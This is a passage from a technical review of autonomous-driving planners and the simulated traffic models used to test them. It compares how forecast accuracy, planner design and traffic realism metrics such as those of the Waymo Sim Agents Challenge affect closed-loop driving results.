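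The drivers in the 2020 experiment also always leave less room than the planner expects, never more. The opposite error would probably cause more delay than danger, because the planner would reject gaps that were opening for it. It could still cause collisions if the driver ahead wanted more room than the planner expected and braked to restore it.

The planners are also old. A basic tree search and a SAC policy from 2020 cannot represent current systems, though the steeper SAC curve is at least consistent with the finding by Distelzweig and colleagues that self-play policies overfit to their training opponents. *Shift & Drift* (2026) tests current planners in nuPlan by adding increasing noise to the ego vehicle's own motion. Most planners score similarly without noise, but at high noise levels scores fall by up to 20 to 30 points. Degradation curves can therefore separate planners with similar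 ordinary scores, but *Shift & Drift* does not perturb the forecasts of other drivers.

### Planners that consider several kinds of driver

The search planner in the 2020 experiment had a single forecast and kept it no matter how the other cars behaved. Later tests gave planners several hypotheses about each driver, and the planners updated their belief about which was right as they drove.

Sunberg and Kochenderfer compared such planners on a simulated four-lane freeway, where the ego vehicle had 1,000 m to get from the rightmost lane to the leftmost. They drew each driver's IDM and MOBIL parameters from the range between timid and aggressive. A planner that assumed every driver was normal therefore overestimated how aggressive some drivers were and underestimated others. It often reached the left lane but caused many unsafe situations. Because vehicles in this simulator cannot crash, the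 researchers counted a run as unsafe if any vehicle braked harder than 4 m/s² or slowed below 15 m/s.

Another planner treated every driver's parameters as a new random draw at each moment, so it could not learn what a particular driver was like. It was safe but overcautious, and never reached the left lane in more than 80% of runs. Compared with these two planners, one that updated a belief about each driver typically halved the rate of unsafe situations or raised the success rate by 50%.

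Sunberg and Kochenderfer also gave some planners a wrong assumption about how driver traits are correlated, for example whether drivers who follow closely also want to drive fast. Some planners assumed that a driver's traits were unrelated and others that they were perfectly linked, while the simulated population varied between these extremes. Performance did not fall abruptly as the assumption became less accurate, and it declined much more gently than one would expect from the BARK result. However, the error was also milder, because every parameter was still within the range that the planner considered possible and the planner could correct its belief by watching each driver.

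In their abstract crossing experiment of 2020, Bernhard and Knoll included a planner that assumes the worst of every other road user, but the planner ran out of time in most trials.

A compromise is to limit how much the planner may rely on its forecast. *Risk-Constrained Interactive Safety under Behavior Uncertainty for Autonomous Driving* (Bernhard and Knoll, 2021) does this with a safety envelope, the distance the ego vehicle needs to stay safe if another vehicle brakes hard. The tester sets β, the largest share of time the planner may expect to spend violating the envelope. A larger β lets the planner drive closer to others, so a wrong forecast can do more harm.

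They tested this in BARK on joining a freeway and turning left, with 100 scenarios per setting. As in their 2020 lane-change study, the other drivers' five parameters kept changing and the planner kept a probability for each of 16 bands. Here the bands covered time gaps from 0 to 4 seconds, while the actual gaps lay between 0.5 and 2.0 seconds. Planners without these probabilities rarely reached their goal. The belief-based planner succeeded more often as β rose, but collisions appeared once β reached 0.6. A version that had the drivers' true models did not collide at any setting. This control, which the 2020 experiment lacked, is good evidence that the wrong forecast caused the collisions.

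Bernhard found a lower collision threshold, a β of 0.2, in a similar test with 200 scenarios per setting. In the left turn, the planner with the true models also collided from 0.2 upwards, so wrong forecasts can't explain all the crashes there. The set-up had changed in several ways, including how the planner defined a collision. When planning, the 2021 version counted anything within half a metre of the ego vehicle, while the later one counted only actual contact. Losing that margin probably explains part of the drop. Bernhard used a β of 0.1 for the remaining experiments. The size of error at which a planner begins to crash depends on its built-in margins as well as its forecast, so a tester comparing two degradation curves needs to know both.

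The kind of hypothesis a planner uses also affects how well it drives. Bernhard compared a planner that used the 16 time-gap bands with one that had only two hypotheses, that a driver would yield or would not. The planner with the bands did better, even when the simulated drivers did alternate between yielding and not yielding. In one freeway merge, it detected between 1.6 and 2.2 seconds that the driver behind was accepting a shorter gap, and it had finished merging by 3.2 seconds. The other planner began to merge only at 3.2 seconds, when its estimate that the driver would yield became certain, and it nearly collided.

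With a fixed β, the planner accepts the same risk when it has just encountered a driver as when it has observed that driver for several seconds. The controller in *When to Probe and When to Act* avoids this by adjusting its caution to how uncertain it predicts it will be about the other driver.

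## Whether more accurate prediction gives better driving

In the BARK experiments, planners crashed more often as their forecasts became less accurate. This suggests that more accurate forecasts should give better driving, and many researchers work on that assumption. They train large neural networks to predict how other road users will move, and rank the networks by how closely the predictions match recorded motion. Several teams have since put such predictors into planners to test whether the higher-ranked ones also give better driving.

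### Average and final displacement error

The usual measures compare the predicted positions of a road user with the positions it really reached. If a forecast has *T* time steps, and ŷ and *y* are the predicted and actual positions, then

$$\text{ADE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat{y}_t - y_t\rVert, \qquad \text{FDE} = \lVert \hat{y}_T - y_T\rVert$$

The average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance between the predicted and actual paths, and the final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the last step. In the earlier example, a car brakes from 10 m/s at 2 m/s². A constant-speed forecast puts it 1, 4, 9 and 16 m too far ahead after 1, 2, 3 and 4 seconds, so the ADE is 7.5 m and the FDE is 16 m.

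Many predictors output several trajectories, commonly six, because a driver might or might not yield. minADE and minFDE count only the error of the closest trajectory. A network that predicts both yielding and not yielding therefore scores well whichever happens, but the planner has to act before anyone knows which trajectory is right. *How vehicles change lanes after encountering crashes* (2026) reports the average error over 20 predictions because a single lucky prediction can lower the minimum.

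The leading predictors are now very close on these measures. *Closing the Loop* notes that only 8 cm separates the top 20 entries on the leaderboard for Waymo's public driving dataset.

### Equal errors, unequal consequences

Suppose two forecasts both miss by 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 m over four seconds, so each has an ADE of 1.25 m and an FDE of 2 m. The first is for a car alongside the ego vehicle and drifts towards the ego lane. If the lanes are 3.5 m wide and the cars 1.8 m wide, the forecast ends with the two cars overlapping, and the planner brakes or swerves for a car that actually stays in its lane. The second is for a car on a road 100 m away and places it 2 m too far along that road, which doesn't affect the plan.

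*Control-Aware Prediction Objectives for Autonomous Driving* (2022) makes the same point using an example with two pedestrians, one ahead of the ego vehicle and one behind it. The standard measures count prediction errors for both equally.

Ivanovic and Pavone (2021), in *Rethinking Trajectory Forecasting Evaluation*, proposed weighting each error by its effect on planning. They fitted a cost function, which scores possible ego motions, to 64 runs of a simulated collision-avoidance policy, and calculated the cost's sensitivity to small changes in each predicted position. In a head-on encounter, two forecasts had identical ADE and FDE, but the sensitivity was 0.90 for the one that veered into the ego vehicle's path and 0.21 for the one that veered away. They wanted the measure not to depend on any particular planner, so that everyone could use it.

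### Eight predictors inside two planners

*What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (Tran, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested eight predictors, ranging from a constant-speed model to large neural networks, in a simulator with crowded streets. Each experiment ran every predictor in 50 scenarios, in which the ego vehicle had to follow a 50 m path among cars, cyclists and pedestrians.

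The study used two planners, RVO and DESPOT. RVO picks a speed that avoids collisions in one predicted future over a short time window, while DESPOT searches through many possible futures. Both controlled only the ego vehicle's speed, and a separate routine steered, so the study provides little evidence about lane changes. The driving score averaged safety, efficiency and comfort. DESPOT rarely collided, so the safety component counted how often anything came within 1 m of the vehicle.

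The researchers measured each predictor's ADE on a fixed set of scenes recorded in the same simulator. This ADE had no significant correlation with the driving score, and with DESPOT, less accurate predictors even tended to go with better driving. When the researchers measured ADE while each predictor was in use, lower ADE was associated with better driving.

Tran and colleagues' explanation is that the ego vehicle's actions change what there is to predict. In a recording, the ego vehicle moves the same way whatever the predictor forecasts. But if a planner changing lanes acts on a forecast that the driver behind won't yield, the ego vehicle stays back, the driver carries on, and the forecast comes true. If another predictor forecasts a yield, the ego vehicle edges over, and that predictor must then forecast how the driver reacts to a car half in the lane. The two predictors face different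 situations, and a fixed dataset contains neither. Tran and colleagues call this difference the dynamics gap.

They attribute 77% of the discrepancy between accuracy and driving to it for RVO, and 70% for DESPOT. The causes overlap, since the same method also attributes 70% of RVO's discrepancy to counting only the best of several predicted trajectories. Their figures also imply that the correlation between error and driving score moved from about 0 to −0.77 for RVO, and from about +0.65 to −0.51 for DESPOT, where −1 would be a perfect match. With only eight predictors, a correlation of −0.51 could easily be chance. The effect could also run the other way, because a planner that drives badly may provoke sudden manoeuvres that are hard to predict.

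Computing time mattered too. The researchers ran DESPOT in real time, and then with the simulation slowed down so that the planner had 10 or 30 times as long to think. These are the driving scores, out of 1, for five of the predictors:

| Predictor | Time per forecast (s) | Real time | 10× slower | 30× slower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant speed | 0.001 | 0.753 | 0.771 | 0.761 |
| Constant acceleration | 0.001 | 0.739 | 0.774 | 0.779 |
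| LSTM (small neural network) | 0.010 | 0.644 | 0.753 | 0.766 |
| HiVT (larger neural network) | 0.024 | 0.616 | 0.730 | 0.753 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.224 | 0.526 | 0.648 | 0.692 |

In real time, a slow predictor leaves little time for the search. The neural networks improved much more with extra time than the two simple formulas did, but constant acceleration still scored highest at the slowest setting.

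Da, Isele and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, repeated the comparison on 9,059 scenarios from the public dataset nuScenes, with a different planner and three learned predictors. For each predictor, lower ADE went with somewhat worse driving (correlations between accuracy and driving score were −0.34 to −0.40). The correlation compares scenes, not predictors, so it doesn't mean that inaccurate predictors are better. For example, forecasts miss by more metres in fast traffic, which may also let the ego vehicle score well on efficiency. Da and colleagues proposed a measure that rewards a wide spread of predictions in dangerous scenes and accuracy in simple ones. Higher scores on this measure went with better driving, but the correlations were only 0.18 to 0.27.

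### What the planner does with the forecast

*Closing the Loop* tested predictors in 50 nuPlan scenes of 15 seconds, with replayed traffic. The researchers picked scenes in which the ego vehicle and another road user were due to reach the same point within three seconds of each other. One planner, MPCC, considers only the most probable trajectory of each road user. The other, RBMPCC, is a contingency planner that prepares several plans for different predicted futures and keeps their first moments identical, so that it can delay choosing between them.

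The table gives each predictor's minADE while driving, and the nuPlan score (out of 1) and collision rate it produces with each planner. The "simple kinematic" predictor continues a car's current motion, either as one constant-speed trajectory or as six variants with some braking, acceleration or turning.

| Predictor | minADE (m) | MPCC score | MPCC collisions | RBMPCC score | RBMPCC collisions |
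|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect forecast | 0 | 0.746 | 12% | 0.881 | 2% |
| Wayformer | 0.87 | 0.654 | 14% | 0.837 | 6% |
| MTR | 0.94 | 0.697 | 12% | 0.818 | 8% |
| MTR-Mini | 0.98 | 0.697 | 16% | 0.850 | 2% |
| AutoBot | 1.07 | 0.585 | 14% | 0.790 | 8% |
| Simple kinematic | 2.93 (one), 1.52 (six) | 0.697 | 18% | 0.748 | 4% |

With MPCC, the kinematic forecast scored the same as MTR, a network with 65 million parameters, and well above AutoBot, but with RBMPCC it scored lowest of all. The contingency planner can use several plausible futures, which the neural networks predict better, and its driving got worse only once the prediction error exceeded about 1.3 m. Ivanovic and Pavone's hope for a measure that suits every planner therefore seems optimistic.

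AutoBot probably did poorly with MPCC because its forecasts were inconsistent from one step to the next. Its most probable trajectory could switch between manoeuvres, and MPCC then kept changing its plan and drove jerkily. The kinematic forecasts were the most consistent. Tran and colleagues found only a weak link between this kind of consistency and driving performance. Their RVO planner carries nothing over between steps, which may make it less sensitive to such switches.

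There were only 50 scenes, so the difference between 2% and 8% collisions is three scenes, and the ranking of the learned predictors is not reliable. The results with perfect forecasts are more informative. MPCC collided in six scenes even when given the exact future movements of other road users, so a better predictor could not have prevented those collisions. RBMPCC scored 0.13 higher with perfect forecasts than with kinematic ones, so more accurate prediction did help that planner.

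### Planners that gain nothing from the truth

In *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2025) gave perfect forecasts to planners that combine prediction and planning in one system. DTPP builds a tree of possible trajectories for the ego vehicle and predicts how others would respond to each. GameFormer predicts the motion of all road users, including the ego vehicle, in several rounds. DIPP predicts an initial plan and then optimises it against the predicted motion of others. They also tested PDM-Closed, which forecasts that other road users will keep a constant speed.

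Each planner drove under three conditions: with its usual forecast, with the true future motion of the ten nearest road users, and with no forecast. The tests were Val14, a set of 1,118 nuPlan scenarios, and interPlan, 80 harder scenes with features such as jaywalkers and dense lane changes. Scores are out of 100. In these tests, Val14 traffic is replayed, while interPlan traffic reacts to the planner, so its "true" future is how the IDM cars would respond to the plan.

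| Planner | Val14: usual | Val14: perfect | Val14: none | interPlan: usual | interPlan: perfect | interPlan: none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 92.8 | 93.8 | 41.1 | 41.9 | – | 30.6 |
| GameFormer + DIPP | 79.8 | 81.0 | 58.1 | 21.3 | 19.0 | 13.2 |
| DIPP | 73.4 | 74.2 | 49.6 | 21.3 | 12.9 | 13.1 |
| DTPP | 64.5 | 53.7 | 51.1 | 37.3 | 25.1 | 21.7 |

Every planner scored lower without a forecast. Replacing the forecast with the true future raised scores by about one point at most, and it lowered DTPP's score on Val14 by 11 points. In one scene, DTPP hit a pedestrian when given the true future but avoided the same pedestrian when using its own inaccurate forecast.

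Distelzweig and colleagues found that perfect forecasts brought no real gain even with replayed human drivers, which suggests that the planners' unfamiliarity with simulated traffic does not explain the result. They conclude that these planners make poor use of predictions. On interPlan, however, DTPP had significantly fewer collisions with perfect forecasts even though its total score fell by 12 points, so it must have lost the points elsewhere, perhaps by making less progress. DTPP also learned how to weigh possible plans while training with its own flawed forecasts, and the margins it learned may not suit perfect ones. Nobody has tested this by retraining DTPP with perfect forecasts.

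Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, found that correct predictions can help when they are already inside the driving network. They studied networks trained by imitation and by reinforcement learning, using linear probes. These are simple classifiers that use a network's internal activity to read off its predictions of where a vehicle will be one to four seconds later. When the researchers altered that activity to correct a wrong prediction about a neighbouring vehicle, the ego vehicle's planned path, read off in the same way, generally moved towards a safer one.

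This is evidence that the networks do use their predictions, though the improvement is in the decoded plan, not in a completed drive. Jeon and colleagues also found that the predictions often came too late. In near-collisions, the networks failed to identify the dangerous vehicle in time, despite good average driving scores. An error averaged over all vehicles and moments can easily hide such a failure.

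### How PDM-Closed chooses a trajectory

PDM-Closed does very well on Val14 with the crudest forecast in the table. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, describe how it works. At each planning step it does the following:

1. It searches the map for a sequence of lanes that leads to the goal, and takes the centreline of those lanes as its path.
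2. It forecasts that every nearby road user will keep its current speed and direction. Red traffic lights on the route count as stationary obstacles.
3. It generates 15 proposals by combining five target speeds, from 20% to 100% of the speed limit, with three sideways positions: on the centreline and 1 m to either side. The IDM sets the acceleration in each proposal, so the ego vehicle slows for whatever is forecast to be ahead of it.
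4. It simulates each proposal for four seconds with a copy of nuPlan's own controller and vehicle model, to find out where the car would really go.
5. It scores the results. Causing a collision, leaving the road or driving into oncoming traffic cuts the score, often to zero. Progress, comfort and time to collision make up the rest.
6. It outputs the proposal with the best score, extended to eight seconds. If even that one is due to collide within two seconds, it brakes hard instead.

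The forecast covers eight seconds, but the planner scores its proposals over only the first four, which is why other descriptions give four seconds as the horizon. The entry that won the 2023 nuPlan challenge added a neural network that adjusted the part of the trajectory beyond the first two seconds. This improved the open-loop score but left the driving unchanged, because nuPlan's controller uses only the first two seconds.

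Dauner and colleagues also removed parts of the planner one at a time. Without the forecast, its score in reactive traffic fell only from 92 to 86, whereas Distelzweig and colleagues report a fall to 40. The two teams probably removed different information. In their 2025 study, Distelzweig and colleagues replaced the predicted positions with zeros, which may also remove the other cars' current positions.

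### Why such a crude forecast was enough

The human drivers' own recorded trajectories score 94 on Val14 in replayed traffic, and PDM-Closed was already within about a point of that, so there was little left to gain. This raises the question of why a planner can score so well by assuming that other road users keep a constant speed.

Frequent replanning is one possible reason. In the nuPlan runs of *Closing the Loop*, the planner produced a new trajectory every 0.1 seconds. If the car ahead starts to brake at 2 m/s², it is 1 m/s slower after half a second, and a constant-speed forecast made then starts from the lower speed. If the car keeps braking, that forecast is still wrong by 16 m four seconds ahead, but the planner acts on only a small part of it before getting a new one.

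Replanning can't be the whole explanation. The search planner in the BARK lane change also replanned at every step, and it still crashed or got stuck when its forecast was wrong. Bae and colleagues' planner replanned at every step too, but among uncooperative drivers it did far worse with a constant-speed forecast than with a perfect one.

Those planners had to move into another vehicle's lane, which PDM-Closed never does. Its proposals are also conservative because each keeps a time gap of 1.5 seconds. At 10 m/s, that means aiming to stay 16 m behind the car in front. If that car brakes at 2 m/s², the constant-speed forecast is off by 4 m after two seconds, well within that gap.

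The 2025 study by Distelzweig and colleagues supports this explanation. They extended PDM-Closed with proposals that move into neighbouring lanes. With 60 proposals each, the extended planner scored 64 on interPlan and PDM-Closed scored 43. So on the hard scenes, PDM-Closed was limited mostly by the manoeuvres available to it. The study did not report results for the extended planner with perfect forecasts, so it doesn't show that the forecast was good enough.

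The scenes may also be too easy to need a forecast of how others will react. In their 2026 benchmark, Distelzweig and colleagues found that lane following with a collision check is enough for near-perfect scores on Val14. In the 50 interactive scenes of *Closing the Loop*, replacing kinematic forecasts with perfect ones raised the score by 5 points out of 100 with MPCC and 13 with RBMPCC, compared with one point for PDM-Closed on Val14. The planners differed as well as the scenes, so the scenes may not explain the whole difference.

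The scoring probably helped too, because PDM-Closed ranks its proposals with nearly the same formula that nuPlan uses to grade the drive. According to Dauner and colleagues, nuPlan's time-to-collision measure also assumes that all road users keep a constant speed and heading, which is the same crude forecast that PDM-Closed uses.

Four seconds of constant-speed prediction sometimes appears to be too little. *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (2024) reports that PDM-Closed did worse than a plain IDM planner when jaywalkers appeared, and attributes this to a short horizon, which it gives as only two seconds.

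Easy scenes and cautious proposals seem the best-supported explanations, but nobody has separated them. One experiment could do so. It would run PDM-Closed on replayed traffic, where a perfect forecast is well defined, and compare constant-speed with perfect forecasts while changing one other thing at a time:

- If easy scenes are the reason, the perfect forecast should pull ahead in interactive scenes even with the original 15 proposals.
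- If cautious proposals are the reason, it should pull ahead only once the planner can change lanes or follow more closely.
- If replanning is the reason, it should pull ahead when the planner updates its trajectory once a second instead of ten times.

The replanning test would need care because the update rate also affects which predictor looks best. *Rectify, Don't Regret* (2026) compares training a predictor on recorded motion alone with training the same predictor in closed loop. The two versions performed about equally well when they predicted six seconds in one go. At the highest update rate, the version trained in closed loop had 17 to 35% fewer collisions, depending on the dataset. With replayed traffic, the test would also miss any benefit of correctly predicting how other drivers respond.

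## The traffic models that planners are tested against

Testing whether a planner correctly predicts other drivers' responses requires a model of those drivers, and the choice of model affects which of the planner's mistakes the test reveals. Many simulators offer little choice of model. *TorchDriveEnv* (Lavington, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists eleven simulators, only three of which have traffic models learned from recorded driving. The others replay recordings, apply hand-written rules or train their traffic by reinforcement learning.

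BehaviorBench (Distelzweig et al., 2026) tests planners in the same scenes against recorded drivers, IDM cars, SMART and several policies trained by self-play.

### Recorded drivers

Replayed traffic, also called log replay, is as realistic as possible while the ego vehicle moves roughly as the recorded car did. But if the planner drives 2 m/s slower than the human did, a car recorded 10 m behind will run into it after five seconds. Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* that replay greatly overstates how aggressive real drivers are, because replayed cars don't react to avoid a crash.

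Replay works best where the ego vehicle has little influence on other road users, such as when it must stop for a pedestrian who is already crossing. It is a poor test of a merge, where the outcome depends on how other drivers respond. Some tests with reactive cars still contain replayed agents. In BehaviorBench, for example, pedestrians and cyclists follow their recorded paths whichever model controls the cars.

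### IDM cars

BehaviorBench's IDM cars use settings similar to nuPlan's: a desired speed of 15 m/s, a time gap of 1.5 seconds, a standstill distance of 1 m, a maximum acceleration of 1 m/s² and a comfortable deceleration of 3 m/s². With these values, a line of cars travelling at 10 m/s settles at gaps of about 18 m, which leaves plenty of room for a merging car.

An IDM car ignores a neighbour that is edging over, but brakes hard as soon as the neighbour counts as the vehicle ahead, as in the earlier cut-in example. Montali and colleagues call such agents overly accommodating, and some human drivers wouldn't let the ego vehicle in at all. A planner that forces its way in will often succeed, and Hagedorn and colleagues warn that planners can exploit this passivity to score well.

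IDM traffic is a reasonable test of following, queueing and stopping. Its parameters are known, so a tester can set the size of a mismatch, as in the BARK experiments. Changing the parameters also adds variety. interPlan does this to create conservative and assertive IDM drivers, which differ only in how they follow the vehicle ahead.

### SMART and the half-second movement

SMART (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) was trained on recorded driving in much the same way as a language model is trained on text. The researchers cut recorded trajectories into half-second pieces and grouped similar pieces to form a fixed vocabulary of short movements, or tokens, such as "straight on at about 10 m/s" or "slow down and bear left". They also cut the map into pieces of road no longer than 5 m. A transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, then learned to predict each vehicle's next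 token from its earlier tokens, the road nearby and the other agents within 50 m.

Two features of SMART matter for testing planners. It takes account of vehicles in every lane, so a simulated driver can respond to a neighbour that has only begun to edge over. It also assigns a probability to every movement in the vocabulary, so it can represent a driver who might either yield or speed up, but not do anything in between.

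Like other models trained by imitation, SMART can drift into situations that its training recordings did not contain. Wu and colleagues tried to prevent this by adding errors during training. They sometimes replaced the token closest to the recorded movement with a near neighbour and continued from the slightly wrong position, to train the network to recover. This only partly solves the problem. When Distelzweig and colleagues let SMART drive the ego vehicle, it left the road in roughly 3 to 7% of scenarios, the highest rate among the planners they compared.

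Hagedorn and colleagues trained a SMART model with 7 million parameters on 150,000 nuPlan scenarios and built it into the simulator as a replacement for the IDM. nuPlan updates the scene ten times a second, whereas SMART works in half-second steps, so the two run together as follows:

1. Every 0.5 seconds, SMART reads the current scene and the last second of everyone's motion, including that of the ego vehicle.
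2. It predicts one token for each vehicle from a vocabulary of 1,024 movements, and the simulator always takes the most probable one.
3. SMART's upsampling procedure converts the token into positions 0.1 seconds apart.
4. nuPlan moves the vehicles along these positions for half a second, and the cycle starts again.

SMART could generate eight seconds of traffic at once, but the cars would then not react to the planner's actions during that time. If the traffic is regenerated more often, a simulated driver may still take up to half a second to start reacting, and a car at 10 m/s covers 5 m in that time.

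In the resulting simulations, SMART cars changed lanes, made U-turns and entered intersections sooner than IDM cars. One SMART car turned right and stopped at the side of the road, so the planner had to steer around it. In another scene, the ego vehicle suddenly changed lanes inside an intersection and a SMART car collided with it. An IDM car might have braked in time, so testing with SMART can expose badly timed lane changes that testing with IDM might miss.

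### One network with several driving styles

Self-play can produce traffic without imitating human drivers. The plain version in BehaviorBench rewards each agent for reaching its goal and penalises it for colliding or leaving the road. The reward does not account for comfort or lane keeping.

The reward-conditioned version is the network mentioned earlier, whose driving style a tester selects by fixing ten reward settings. Its reward is richer, and Distelzweig and colleagues modelled it on that of a large self-play system called GigaFlow. The settings varied widely during training, with speed limits anywhere between 5 and 50 m/s. These are the main ones for the three profiles:

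| Setting | Aggressive | Normal | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit (m/s) | 45 | 20 | 10 |
| Time-to-collision limit (s) | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| Collision penalty | 0.3 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Penalty for leaving the road | 0.3 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Discomfort penalty | 0 | 0.015 | 0.033 |

Time to collision is the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the closing speed. A driver closing at 2 m/s breaks its time-to-collision limit when the gap falls below 16 m if cautious, 6 m if normal and 2 m if aggressive. Breaking this limit or the speed limit subtracts 0.1 from the reward per time step. Reaching the goal adds 1, so one second of speeding, or ten time steps, cancels that reward. A crash subtracts the listed penalty plus a tenth of the driver's speed in m/s, which at 10 m/s comes to 1.3 for the aggressive driver and 4.0 for the other two.

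A reward does not guarantee the intended behaviour, so Distelzweig and colleagues tested each profile by having it drive the ego vehicle among IDM cars in Interactive1k, a set of 1,000 scenes they selected from Waymo's recordings for being especially interactive. The aggressive profile collided most often, and the other two collided equally rarely. The normal profile gave by far the most comfortable ride. The cautious one was much jerkier, apparently because it kept slowing down to respect its speed limit and adjusting its speed to keep a wide gap.

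They also changed one setting of the normal profile at a time. Halving the speed limit cut the average speed from 9.0 to 6.7 m/s, and removing the discomfort penalty raised comfort violations from 0.6 to 5.1 per episode. Cutting the collision penalty to a tenth raised the at-fault collision rate from 3.7% to 4.9%. That is 12 more scenes out of 1,000, so the increase may be partly due to chance. Changing the lane alignment setting had no clear effect.

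In these checks, the profiles drove the ego vehicle among IDM cars. When a planner is being tested, they control the surrounding traffic instead and mostly interact with one another. In example clips of this traffic, the cars mostly behave as labelled. Aggressive ones tailgate and overtake, and cautious ones leave large gaps and yield. But some behave oddly. One cautious car stayed at the entrance to an intersection for the whole clip, although the human driver in the original recording had crossed at once. Another reversed to make room for an aggressive car turning across its path.

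### Scoring realism

Displacement error is a weak measure of a traffic model's realism, because a simulated driver can yield where the recorded driver didn't and still be behaving normally. A low collision rate isn't enough either, since a model that kept every car parked would have no collisions. The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a public competition for traffic models, instead estimates how probable the recorded driving is under each model.

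An entrant receives about one second of a recorded scene and simulates the next eight seconds 32 times. For every road user, the organisers take nine measurements in three groups:

- **Motion:** speed, acceleration, turning speed and turning acceleration.
- **Interaction:** distance to the nearest object, collisions and time to collision.
- **Map:** distance to the road edge and whether the road user left the road.

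They collect the simulated values of each measurement in a histogram and look up how much of it falls where the recorded value lies. If *p*(*x*ₜ) is that share for the recorded value at time step *t*, the score for the measurement is

$$m = \exp\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t)\right)$$

The realism score is a weighted average of the nine results. In the 2023 version, collisions and road departures each counted twice as much as any of the other seven.

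Even a perfect copy of the recording scores less than 1, because the histogram combines all time steps. Suppose a car accelerates steadily from 5 to 10 m/s and the histogram has bars 1 m/s wide. If the model reproduces this exactly in all 32 runs, each bar holds a fifth of the values, so the speed score is 0.2. Montali and colleagues combined the time steps so that a model would not lose points for producing the right behaviour a second late.

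Distelzweig and colleagues applied the 2024 version of the metric to their traffic models. These are the results on Interactive1k, with the average displacement error for comparison:

| Traffic model | Realism | Motion | Interaction | Map | Error (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded driving | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0 |
| SMART | 0.74 | 0.37 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 3.7 |
| Self-play, normal | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 6.0 |
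| Self-play, aggressive | 0.68 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 5.4 |
| Self-play, cautious | 0.68 | 0.26 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 14.1 |
| IDM | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 7.4 |
| Plain self-play | 0.64 | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 6.5 |
| Random motion | 0.41 | 0.05 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 34.0 |

Random motion scores 0.41, so the useful range of scores is narrow. SMART's score is about 85% of the way from random motion to recorded driving, the IDM's is two-thirds of the way, and plain self-play's is somewhat lower than the IDM's.

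The aggressive and cautious profiles both score 0.68 overall but drive very differently. The cautious one is on average 14 m away from the human paths, and it scores only 0.02 for speed because the human drivers hardly ever drove at the speeds it chose. It makes up for this by almost never colliding. Of the three profiles, the aggressive one came closest to the human paths, probably because its speed was nearest to that of the human drivers. The labels therefore describe the profiles only relative to one another, and "normal" does not mean typical of human drivers.

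Some of SMART's lead may also come from the metric rewarding variety between runs. For the IDM and the three profiles, the best of the 32 runs had the same displacement error as the average run, so the runs were presumably identical. SMART's best run was off by 1.7 m, less than half the error of its average run, so its runs did differ. Montali and colleagues tested the Wayformer predictor as a traffic model, and it scored 0.34 when they repeated its most probable trajectory 32 times and 0.42 when they sampled different ones. The SMART cars in nuPlan always make the most probable movement, so they are probably less realistic by this metric than the version that competed in the challenge.

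A high score also doesn't show how a traffic model would respond to an unusual planner. In BehaviorBench's realism test, one model controls every vehicle in the scene, including the ego vehicle. Recorded driving gets the top score, even though replayed vehicles wouldn't react to a planner. Montali and colleagues suggest testing each traffic model with planners that the team that submitted it has never seen, which would be closer to what a planner benchmark needs.

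### Why the nuPlan figures differ

Hagedorn and colleagues also compare the IDM with SMART, and their results favour SMART much more strongly than BehaviorBench's do. The IDM has a realism score of 0.62 and a displacement error of 9.6 m, while SMART has 0.76 and 0.75 m. The IDM's error is 13 times as large as SMART's, compared with twice as large in BehaviorBench.

The 0.62 almost certainly comes from a different competition, the 2025 Scenario Generation Challenge. Hagedorn and colleagues took their Waymo scores from other publications, including *UniTSG* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2025), which lists an entry in that challenge called OffReg-IDM. Its realism, motion and interaction scores of 0.6185, 0.4815 and 0.7197 round to the nuPlan study's figures for the IDM, and its map score of 0.5668 matches if truncated to two decimal places. According to Waymo's *Scenario Generation* page, entrants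 receive only the ego vehicle's history and must also decide where all the other road users start. The organisers then score the road users collectively instead of one by one.

An IDM entry can therefore lose points there for putting cars in the wrong places, which has nothing to do with how the IDM drives. The maximum score also differs. *SHRED* (2025), which describes a set of rule-based entries to the same competition, puts the theoretical upper bound at 0.692, and the best of them scored 0.624. A score of 0.62 is thus fairly close to the maximum in that competition, and the difference between it and SMART's 0.76 is not meaningful.

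Wu and colleagues obtained SMART's score of 0.76 with a model trained on Waymo's recordings, whereas the cars in nuPlan are controlled by a model trained on nuPlan's recordings. When Wu and colleagues trained SMART only on nuPlan data and tested it on Waymo scenes, it scored 0.72. Traffic models, like planners, do worse in places they weren't trained on. The metric has also changed. The same SMART model scored 0.66 under the 2023 rules and 0.76 under the 2024 rules. A later variant by Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2025) scored 0.785 in the 2025 challenge, which is comparable with the 2024 score only if the rules stayed the same.

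The displacement error of 0.75 m is harder to explain, and the nuPlan study doesn't describe how the researchers measured it. For the same size of model on Waymo data, Wu and colleagues report 1.41 m for the best of 32 attempts, so an average of 0.75 m over eight seconds of free driving would be surprisingly good. One guess is that nuPlan's scenes are easier, with more cars standing still. Another is that the measurement restarted from the recorded positions every half second, which would stop errors from building up.

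BehaviorBench's comparison is more reliable because it uses the same scenes and metric for every model. SMART is more realistic than the IDM in both studies, but the nuPlan table exaggerates the difference.

### Realistic traffic and difficult traffic

A planner that crashes among SMART cars has probably failed in a situation that could occur on the road. A crash among self-play cars is harder to interpret. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that policies trained to maximise a reward can diverge from human behaviour, act unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with people. If a planner gets stuck because the car in front is reversing to give way, its developers may learn little. Tuning the planner to cope with such cars could even make it drive worse among humans.

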